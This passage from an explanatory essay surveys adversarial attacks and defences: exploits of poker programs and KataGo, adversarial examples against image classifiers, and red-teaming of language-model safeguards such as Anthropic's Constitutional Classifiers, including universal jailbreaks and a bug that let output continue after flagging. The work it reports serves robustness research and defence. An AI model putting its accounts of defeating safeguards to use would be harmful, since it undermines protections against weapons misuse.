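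Most of the programs' losses came from card abstraction. Against all four programs, the attacker made most of its gains with only one ordinary bet size and the option of going all-in, and the programs had almost always prepared for both. They probably lost because a program has to play all the hands in one group alike, whereas the attacker knows exactly how good its own hand is.

These figures are strong evidence about the worst case, but an ordinary opponent would do less well. The developers gave Lisý and Bowling an interface that showed how the program would play every hand it might hold. An ordinary opponent sees only the program's actions and sometimes its cards, and would have to play many hands to learn as much.

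### A Go player that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it, leaving no empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, an open-source program, learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches for each move. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

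Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. Self-play programs learn from the moves of both sides, but this attacker learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because the attacker began with random moves, they trained it first against weak early versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger versions as it improved.

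Wang and colleagues' first attacker made KataGo pass too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and under the computer rules KataGo got no credit for territory that still had enemy stones in it. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker no longer won any games this way.

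The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it exploited a different weakness with the *cyclic attack*. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group in time, but its network misjudges the danger until it is too late.

This attacker used less than 14% as much compute as KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions for each move. It also won some games against other strong Go programs without any training against them. Earlier research had found a similar weakness in a copy of AlphaZero, another self-taught program. The copy lost 65% of games to a trained opponent when the copy used 800 visits.

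The attacker beats KataGo without playing Go well. According to the project's web page *Human games*, Tony Wang, a novice, beat the attacker convincingly, though it was at a disadvantage because it predicted his moves as if he were KataGo. So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the attacker. A single scale of playing strength can't represent these results. Strong human players have since learned the cyclic attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

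Self-play may explain the flaw. A program that plays only against copies of itself probably sees few large rings with an enemy group inside, so ring positions carry almost no weight in its average performance, and the inequality for over-weighted inputs gives no useful limit.

### Training KataGo on known attacks

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developer had begun the first in December 2022, when he started some of KataGo's practice games from positions with rings like those in the cyclic attack. These games made up 0.08% of the total at first and later a few tenths of a percent.

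By May 2023, an updated KataGo beat the old attacker in 94.1% of games even without search, according to the project's web page, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But when Wang and colleagues retrained the attacker against the updated KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo. Against the network of December 2023, a retrained cyclic attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another attacker exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo would needlessly give away two stones, apparently because it predicted that it could capture one in return, but the rule against repeating an earlier position prevented the capture. This let the attacker revive a group that had seemed dead. The "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits.

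In February 2024 the developer added positions from both attackers to KataGo's training. By May the cyclic attacker's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3% and the gift attacker's from 91% to zero, at the same search depths. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older cyclic attacker against the May network. After the equivalent of 293 days of training on one GPU, it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, using a larger, more oblong ring.

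In their introduction, Tseng and colleagues describe a rise from 0% to 92% for an attacker retrained with 8% as much compute as the defence. They appear to mean this attacker, although they do not give the search depth for the 92%. The 8% seems to come from comparing about 1,450 GPU-days of retraining since the original cyclic attack with about 18,400 GPU-days of KataGo's training over the same contest. Nearly all of KataGo's GPU-days went into ordinary self-play, so the 8% is a poor guide to how much compute the defence itself took.

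### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence was *iterated adversarial training*. In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues first trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its ability to play normally.

With enough search, each new KataGo usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a plain-language account of the same work, reports that this robustness did not carry over to new attackers. The ninth attacker beat the ninth KataGo in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

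All nine attackers used rings, which differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. A human player who can defend against one of these variations can almost certainly defend against all of them, but KataGo seems to have learned each one separately.

Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker that had never seen the first eight improved versions. Although it started from an early attacker that did not yet use rings, it still found a cyclic attack. With less than 5% of the compute used for the defended program, it won 81% of games at 512 visits.

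Over all nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, or 18 times as much. So repairing a known weakness took far less computation than finding the next one. This partly supports the attacker's complaint that the work is hard, but it also limited the defence, because the researchers ran out of computing budget before they ran out of attacks.

The attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly against the KataGo of their round, but the ninth attacker beat all three of those versions. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck on poor strategies. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a program is robust. The same was true in poker, where local best response lost to a program that a better opponent could exploit.

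### A different kind of network

KataGo's network was *convolutional*, meaning that it builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large rings. A *transformer* can relate distant points on the board directly, so as a third defence Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based Go program from scratch. It reached about the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals.

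Without retraining, the original cyclic attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After retraining, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. So the convolutional design can't be the only cause of the weakness, and the way these programs learn from self-play is a more likely cause. However, the transformer had much less training than KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a deeper transformer would do better.

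### What the defences achieved

The table shows the main results from Tseng and colleagues. The last column compares the total compute used to develop the attacker, including the earlier versions it was built from, with the total used to develop the program.

| Program | Attacker | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million | 10% |
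| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

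The defences did make attacks harder. The undefended KataGo lost 72% of games even when it searched ten million positions, whereas the defended versions lost 27% to 56% with about 150 times less search. The fresh attacker needed about four times as much training to succeed when KataGo searched 1,024 visits as when it searched 256, and at 4,096 visits it stopped improving with a win rate of only 4%. The retrained cyclic attacker of December 2023 built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, which Tseng and colleagues take as a sign that KataGo had fewer weaknesses left.

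But search did not solve the problem, because against the strongest attackers the defended programs needed more extra search to start winning than they would have needed to beat a copy of themselves. The nine rounds also seem to have made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The version the defence started from beat the final one in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

How much a 4% win rate matters depends on whether the attacker needs to win only once. If one win is enough and the attacker can freely start new games, a 4% win rate produces a win after about 25 games on average, and a 42% win rate gives a 93% chance of at least one win in five games. If the harm is proportional to the number of wins, cutting the attacker's win rate from 81% to 4% removes 95% of the harm.

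### Newer Go programs

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two designs by placing transformer layers between convolutional ones. They trained this network and a purely convolutional one on a million games between strong human players. Against four KataGo networks, the mixed network won 60.9% of games and the convolutional one 53.6%.

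Ju and colleagues then played both networks against the original cyclic attacker, 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70% of these games and the mixed one 24%. This is good evidence that the mixed network evaluates rings better, but weak evidence that it is robust, because they did not retrain the attacker. KataGo had also defended well against the original attacker before retrained ones beat it.

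KataGo itself has now changed design. In July 2026 its developers announced on its training site the first official version to support transformers, and the main training run began switching to them in August. By September the highest-rated network was a transformer, and the developers expected further gains from fixing problems in its training. The ratings come from games between a variety of KataGo networks, to avoid circular results, as in rock-paper-scissors. Such games can show that the new networks are stronger on average, but not how they would do against an attacker trained to beat them. The results from Tseng and colleagues suggest that a change of design would not be enough by itself.

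### How far the results carry over to other defences

In both games, a program's average strength was a poor measure of its worst case. The no-limit poker programs were within hundredths of a big blind of each other in a tournament, but more than three big blinds away from safe play. KataGo could beat any human, yet lose almost every game to an opponent that a novice could beat. In limit poker, researchers could calculate Cepheus's exploitability, the most that any opponent could win against it on average. Cepheus was safe because that amount was tiny, regardless of how often it beat ordinary players.

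Nobody can do the same calculation for Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions, so any claim that a Go program has only a small gap rests on attackers having failed so far. Tseng and colleagues regard Go as a favourable case for the defender, because the program is far stronger than people and the attacker has few legal moves. They argue that robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in less orderly settings. That seems right for systems that learn in a similar way and face attackers with similar access.

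The attackers, however, could query a frozen copy of the program as often as they liked, and losing a practice game used only computing time. An attacker who can download or buy a product has much the same advantage, but one who has to probe a live system risks detection with each failure. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might also defend itself by updating while the attacker is still learning, but none of the three defences they tested did this.

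Self-play training may also explain much of the Go results. Tseng and colleagues suggest, as possible remedies, training against a varied population of opponents or using methods that aim more directly at an equilibrium, as some poker programs do. Simpler safeguards may also help against weaknesses that people already understand. One hand-written rule ended the passing trick, and an amateur who took over from KataGo at the right moment could beat every attack in their study. Knowing when to take over is difficult, because the attack makes KataGo's own estimate of who is winning unreliable.

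## Experiments with image classifiers

An *image classifier* is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns a label such as "dog" or "truck". The best ones label ordinary test pictures almost perfectly. In 2013 two groups of researchers showed that an attacker can still change the label by altering a picture so slightly that people often see no difference. The altered picture is called an *adversarial example*.

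An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate whether raising or lowering each number in a picture makes the correct label less likely. He shifts each number slightly in the harmful direction, recalculates, and repeats. If the total change exceeds a set limit, he scales it back. This method, called *projected gradient descent*, works because a picture contains so many numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. If each shift moves the network's score by 0.001, together they move it by about 3. Random shifts would mostly cancel out and move it by about 0.06.

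### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Nobody can write down the correct label for every possible photograph, so it is hard to measure what share a classifier gets wrong. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) replaces photographs with a problem in which every answer is known. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, which is a point in 500-dimensional space. Half of the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The network has to tell which sphere a point is on.

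Researchers trained a network on 50 million random points and tested it on 20 million new ones, half from each of two spheres. It made no mistakes, so its error rate was probably below about 1 in 10 million.

They then attacked the network using projected gradient descent, starting from a random point on the inner sphere and moving the point back onto the sphere after every step so that the correct answer never changed. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the two closest of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. Nearly every point that the network classified correctly was therefore close to one that it got wrong.

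The attack found errors only when there were many dimensions. With 2 dimensions, the same network learned the task from 100 points and made no errors. With 10 to 90 dimensions, the attack found no errors, although some may have existed. At 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error was about 0.7.

### Why the nearest error is so close

The squares of the coordinates of any point on a sphere of radius 1 add up to 1. With 500 coordinates, the average square is 1/500, so a typical coordinate is only about 0.045. Whichever point on the sphere we call the north pole, the height of a random point above the equator is one of its coordinates, so nearly the whole surface lies close to the equator.

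If a network's errors form a cap around the pole of a sphere and cover 1% of its surface, the cap on an ordinary globe would end about 11 degrees from the pole. In 500 dimensions, it would have to extend to within 6 degrees of the equator, so almost every point on the sphere would be close to an error.

A cap is also the best case for the defender. By an older result in geometry, any other set of errors of the same size is at least as close to the average point. Gilmer and colleagues used this to prove a limit for every classifier on this problem, whatever its design. The average distance to the nearest error is at most about

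z/√n

where n is the number of dimensions and z is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with a probability equal to the error rate. At an error rate of 1%, z is 2.33, and √500 is 22.4, which gives 0.10.

| Error rate on random points | Greatest possible average distance to the nearest error (n = 500) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.21 |
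| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10^20 | 0.41 |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10^18 moves the nearest error only about four times further away. Gilmer and colleagues checked the limit on this distance in 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance was close to the greatest possible for that error rate, so better engineering could have increased it very little without also lowering the error rate.

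### A network with no errors

The limit applies only if some errors remain. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose form suits the problem. After rotating the axes, it multiplies the square of each coordinate by a learned weight, adds the results, and answers "outer sphere" if the total is above 1. The squares add up to 1 on the inner sphere and 1.69 on the outer one, so the network classifies every point correctly if and only if all 500 weights lie between 0.59 and 1, which anyone can check by reading the weights.

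After training on 50 million points, all 500 weights were in this range, so the network had no adversarial examples at all. After training on 1 million points, the network again made no mistakes on 20 million random tests, but 325 of the 500 weights were outside the range. Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about 10^-20. (A caption in the same paper has 394 wrong weights and an error rate of 10^-11.)

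A network with wrong weights can look perfect on random points because the errors average out. Suppose one weight is 1.2 and the other 499 are 0.8. The weighted sum of squared coordinates is about 0.8 for a typical point on the inner sphere and about 1.35 for one on the outer sphere, and the network classifies both correctly. It misclassifies an inner point only if the first coordinate's square makes up more than half of the unweighted sum. The chance of that at random is far below 1 in 10^70, but an attacker who knows the weights can find such a point by increasing the first coordinate.

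At an error rate of 10^-20, someone testing random points would need about 7 × 10^19 tries to have a 50% chance of finding one error. Gilmer and colleagues' attack took at most 1,000 steps from each starting point.

In another test they set all the weights correctly and then continued training. The training minimized the average loss, which kept falling, but after 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples again.

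### Errors in noisy photographs

Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, so the theorem does not carry over directly. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by constructing a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Real errors are therefore much closer than they have to be, and a defender can push them back without lowering the error rate on ordinary digits.

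For photographs, the error rate on noisy pictures turns out to be a better guide. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, added a random amount to every number in a picture and counted how often the label changed. If the boundary between two labels were flat, the distance from the original picture to the nearest error would be

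σ × z

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and z comes from the error rate on noisy copies, as before. With σ = 0.1 and errors on 1% of noisy copies, the nearest error is at 0.23.

This formula does not include the number of dimensions, but that number determines how far the noisy copies are from the original. A typical noisy copy is 0.17 away when a picture has 3 numbers, and 5.54 away when it has 3,072, as in the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 test set. A classifier that is right about 99% of random changes of size 5.54 can therefore still be wrong about a deliberate change 24 times smaller.

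Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 categories. For most pictures, the nearest error that an attack could find was about as far away as the formula predicts. In one photograph of a panda, for example, noise led the network to answer "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula puts the nearest such error at 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. (Another wrong label was much closer, at 0.024.)

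This is good evidence that adversarial examples are ordinary errors that an attacker has searched for. It also gives defenders an easy check, since they can measure errors in noise by random sampling, without building an attack. Ford and colleagues ran the check on several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none of them did better in noise than an undefended network. The check is not perfect, because one MNIST network resisted small deliberate changes without doing any better in noise.

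Repairs also had side effects. In *adversarial training*, developers attack their own network during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered pictures, much as KataGo's developers did with positions from the cyclic attack. On CIFAR-10, this improved accuracy on noisy and blurred pictures but cut it from about 86% to 55% on pictures with severely altered contrast.

### Whether adversarial examples are inevitable

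If every classifier must have adversarial examples, defenders can never close the gap. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved that this is so under certain conditions. They treat a picture as a point in a cube with n dimensions, where each number runs from 0 to 1. Take any class of pictures to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. The probability that a random picture from this class either has the wrong label already, or gets one after a change of size ε, is at least

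1 - U × e^(-πε²) / (2πε)

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives this corrected form, because the original has a misprint in the exponent. U is the greatest density of the class relative to the density of a class spread evenly over the whole cube.

The proof uses the same geometry as the spheres example. The region outside the class fills at least half of the cube, and when the cube has many dimensions, almost every point in it is close to any region that large. If the class is spread evenly across the cube, U is 1, and a change of size 1 succeeds for at least 99.3% of pictures. For a CIFAR-10 picture, a change of that size is less than 2% of the cube's longest diagonal. The theorem applies even to a classifier that makes no mistakes on unaltered pictures.

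The formula's guarantee depends on U. If the pictures in a class used only half of the range of each of the 3,072 numbers, U would be 2^3072, and the formula would guarantee nothing for changes smaller than about 26, nearly half of the diagonal. Real pictures are far from evenly spread, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours.

Shafahi and colleagues listed other possible ways around the limit. A classifier could answer "don't know" for most of the cube, although an attacker could still force that answer. Adversarial examples might also exist but be too hard to compute. Shafahi and colleagues called the original question "ill-posed", because the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change. But they suspected that for complex pictures the limits may be far worse than one would expect.

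Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, noted that human vision is already a classifier that copes well with tiny changes. They proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all of its probability on a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. That is not enough, because two classes might be concentrated in the same small region. If the regions also stay almost entirely separate when each is widened by twice the size of the attacker's change, a robust classifier does exist, and it labels every point near a class's region as that class.

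This removes the proof that defence is hopeless, but it does not show how to find the regions. Pal and colleagues built a classifier with guarantees for data that lie close to a few flat surfaces, but acknowledged that real data may not have this structure.

### Larger pictures

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues examined whether real pictures are concentrated in this way. They drew the smallest box they could around each class of pictures, lined up with the directions in which the class varies most. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average class's box was about 45% as wide as the full range in each direction at 32 by 32 pixels, and about 5% as wide at 96 by 96. On these figures, Shafahi and colleagues' formula gives no guarantee.

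The estimate is rough because the researchers had only 300 original photographs of each seed and added flipped, rotated and cropped copies. These copies cluster around the originals, which probably makes the classes look more concentrated than they are. The researchers did not measure whether the classes were well separated, which Pal and colleagues' positive result also requires.

They then trained 192 networks on three sets of pictures at four sizes, with and without defences, and attacked every network. The change shown in the table is the typical shift in each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of the pictures it had labelled correctly.

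| Pictures | Change needed at 64 × 64 pixels | Change needed at 400 × 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AI-generated pictures (the task is to name the generator) | 2.2 | 0.4 |

Larger pictures were easier to attack, even though the impossibility theorems do not apply to them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry or the design of the networks. Geometry alone is unlikely to explain the difference. A classifier for large pictures could average each one down to 64 by 64 pixels and apply the small network. Averaging can't increase an attack's typical shift per value, so this classifier would be about as robust as the small network, although it might lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures. The networks trained on large pictures were less robust than that, so much of the weakness probably comes from how they learn.

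Shafahi and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. They proved that this leaves the best possible robustness per pixel unchanged, but found that networks trained in the ordinary way were much easier to fool on the enlarged digits.

### Robust accuracy on standard benchmarks

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a set limit. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures it with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. For CIFAR-10, the attacker may usually change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

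As of April 2026, the best model on that test labelled 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly and 73.71% of attacked ones. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues presented it in 2024 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, and trained it with 300 million synthetic pictures. An older copy of the table, on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, lists 71.07% on attacked pictures as the best result of 2023. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the RobustBench record for attacked pictures is 42.66%, by a model presented in 2023.

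The records did not improve in 2025 or early 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 98 CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard, and none was newer than 2024. Researchers may have hit a limit, or it may only be that fewer of them submit new models.

Bunzel also measured how much worse robust models perform on ordinary pictures by comparing each one with an undefended network of the same or a similar design.

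| Test set and limit per colour value | Average accuracy on unaltered pictures | Average robust accuracy | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps (98 models) | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps (38 models) | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, 4 steps (30 models) | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

Under proportional loss, the defence may not be worth having. If attackers alter only one picture in a hundred, the 7.59 points of accuracy lost on the other 99 probably matter more than the pictures saved. Under threshold loss, the best defence is weak. An attacker who can try ten pictures against the model with 73.71% accuracy under attack has about a 95% chance that at least one works, if the attempts are independent.

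Even against tiny changes, the best of these classifiers fails on 26% of pictures. That is far short of a 99.9% defence, so the benchmarks can't show how hard it would be for an attacker to find the last 0.1%.

### Why many defences failed

Developers have often announced defences that seemed to stop every attack but failed once attackers studied them. Shafahi and colleagues name seven, all presented at a single conference in 2018, that new attacks soon defeated. Early adversarial training stopped attacks that altered the picture in one step, but it too failed when attackers switched to many small steps.

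Many of the failed defences hid the errors without removing them. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to one of eight levels before the network receives the picture. A tiny change in a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the attacker calculates that small changes have no effect, and projected gradient descent stops at the first step. The attacker can still find adversarial examples by calculating the effect of small changes as if there were no rounding, then testing the result on the full system.

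This also happens to newer defences, though less severely. MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adds an extra step to a network already trained for robustness, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack. An attack that replaced the extra step with a smooth approximation lowered the score to 73.10%, below the record of 73.71%. On CIFAR-100 the score fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, also below the record. Bunzel's ranking uses the 75.28% figure and so puts MeanSparse first.

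Each robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, since a better attack can only lower it. Researchers can't calculate that figure for large networks, because finding the nearest misclassified input exactly is NP-hard. As with the Go programs, a failed attack is weak evidence that a defence is sound. The recent corrections are small, which is more reassuring because it suggests that AutoAttack now comes close to the strongest known attacks on this kind of defence.

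### The attacker in these experiments

In nearly all these tests, as in the Go experiments, the attacker can practise on a copy of the program as much as he likes. An error rate of 10^-20 could be excellent protection against an attacker who can only query a remote service, such as a classifier that guards a language model, and has to search at random.

The tests also allow the attacker only tiny changes, though few real attackers are so limited. Someone who wants to get a forbidden photograph past a filter can crop it, rotate it or draw on it, as long as people can still recognise it. Ford and colleagues noted that adversarially trained networks remain sensitive to changes slightly larger than those used in their training.

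Even accidental changes to an image can do more damage than benchmarks show. Ford and colleagues found that an ImageNet network trained on noisy pictures correctly labelled 57% of very noisy photographs, but only 10% of the same photographs after JPEG compression, which people can hardly notice.

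## Tests of the safeguards on language models

An attacker who fools an image classifier in the laboratory usually has a copy of it. Most people who attack a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude have to send their attempts to the company that runs it, which can record them, close the account and change the defence. Tests on language models therefore come closer than the earlier ones to a contest in which the defender can respond.

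### What the safeguards are for

Companies train language models to refuse dangerous requests. Some also run *classifiers*, separate programs that read the conversation and block harmful material. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help these safeguards should prevent.

The worst case companies plan for is a model that helps someone without scientific training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, argue that such a person can't check the answers and so needs reliable, detailed help at nearly every step. They therefore concentrate on the *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on the vast majority of questions in a field.

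An attacker using an ordinary jailbreak has to succeed repeatedly to get help with every step of a weapons process. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, the best attacker got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If an attacker needed detailed answers to all ten steps of a process, the chance of getting them would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This calculation overstates the protection, because an attacker who is stuck on one step can look for help elsewhere. A universal jailbreak removes the protection because it works on all the steps.

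Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate example conversations from the rules, and trained two classifiers on the examples. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the answer while the model is writing it and can stop it partway.

### Why a high block rate can mislead

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web page on the same work, describes an automated test in which the company sent 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts to Claude. The success rate was 86% without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers also stopped more than 95% of the types of attempt that Sharma and colleagues had kept out of the training data.

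These figures are averages over a fixed list of prompts. An adaptive attacker might find a feature that the 440 or so successful prompts share and then succeed nearly every time. Even an attacker who drew prompts at random would, by the repeated-trial formula, have a better than even chance of at least one success in 16 tries.

A block rate also depends on how good the attempts were. Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the prompts that paid testers had written and ran them on several versions of Claude. Only about 16% succeeded against a version with no safety training, probably because the testers had reworded their questions so heavily that the answers no longer contained much forbidden material. Ordinary safety training cut the figure to 14%, and adding two classifiers cut it to 0.5%, a further 28-fold reduction. The resulting 99.5% block rate therefore partly reflects weak prompts.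 An improved pair of classifiers did better on the same prompts, but the testers had been trying to beat the earlier pair, so Sharma and colleagues caution that the result may not be representative.

### Thousands of hours of paid attacks

*Red-teaming*, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission, comes closer to the worst case. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 were active. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and earned $95,000 in total. To win the full prize, a tester had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as the answer from a model without safeguards.

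None of the 113 reports achieved this. Nine answered more than six questions at half detail, but none answered more than five at full detail. Most of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the grading, for instance with very long answers that gained points through length alone. One report looked universal at first, but it relied on a programming mistake that let the model continue for up to 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) after the classifier had flagged a problem. As with the verified servers, the fault was in the code around the part that the designers had worked on hardest.

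This result has two limitations. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a commercial product. Also, 4,720 hours is about two and a half years of one person's full-time work, which a state agency with a hundred staff could match in little more than a week.

Anthropic then built a more practical version, limited to chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. It also increased the computing required by 23.7%. A version built the same way for the wider range of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic.

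In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its safeguards designed to block questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts, spending about 3,700 hours. The system held for five days. Then four participants got answers to all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic judged borderline universal. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

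Anthropic gives two reasons why the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in real use it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses they found. Both points are fair, but the challenge still showed that thousands of hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak did not mean that none existed.

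### The successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems. The first implemented the older design, which judged the user's message and the model's answer separately. The second used one classifier to judge both together. The third ran a small classifier on every conversation and a larger one only on those the small one flagged as suspicious, about a tenth. The fourth replaced the small classifier with a *probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computation.

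Testers again tried to extract answers, this time to eight questions. A *high-risk vulnerability* is an attack that gets more than five of them answered with at least half the detail.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
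| One classifier for both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then large | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system clearly needs much less extra computing than the 2025 version, about 1% compared with 23.7% by Anthropic's figures. The fall in refusals is smaller than the company's announcement suggests. Anthropic describes an 87% fall, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the fall about a third.

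The gain in security is harder to establish, because the counts are so small. If the final system were exactly as weak as the older design, testers would have expected to find 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems taken together make a better case. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the older design, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. (The comparison is rough, since the guarded models, the questions and the bounty terms also changed between tests.)

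The time needed to find a flaw rose between the first and second systems, then fell. The four universal jailbreaks of the older design took an average of 27 hours each, and the only one against the second system took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the third system took 33 hours on average, and the only one in the final system took 30.

Some successful attacks also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to Claude Opus 4 and tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. They find this only slightly reassuring, because the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find a method that reduces the model's performance less.

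### How long experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks the safeguards of several companies with their agreement, so its results do not depend on one developer's tests. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and these reliably extracted forbidden information that was nearly as accurate as answers from a similar model without safeguards.

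AISI compared how long it took to get past the safeguards on two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests for help with biological misuse. Testers got past the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The later system took more than 7 hours of expert work, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

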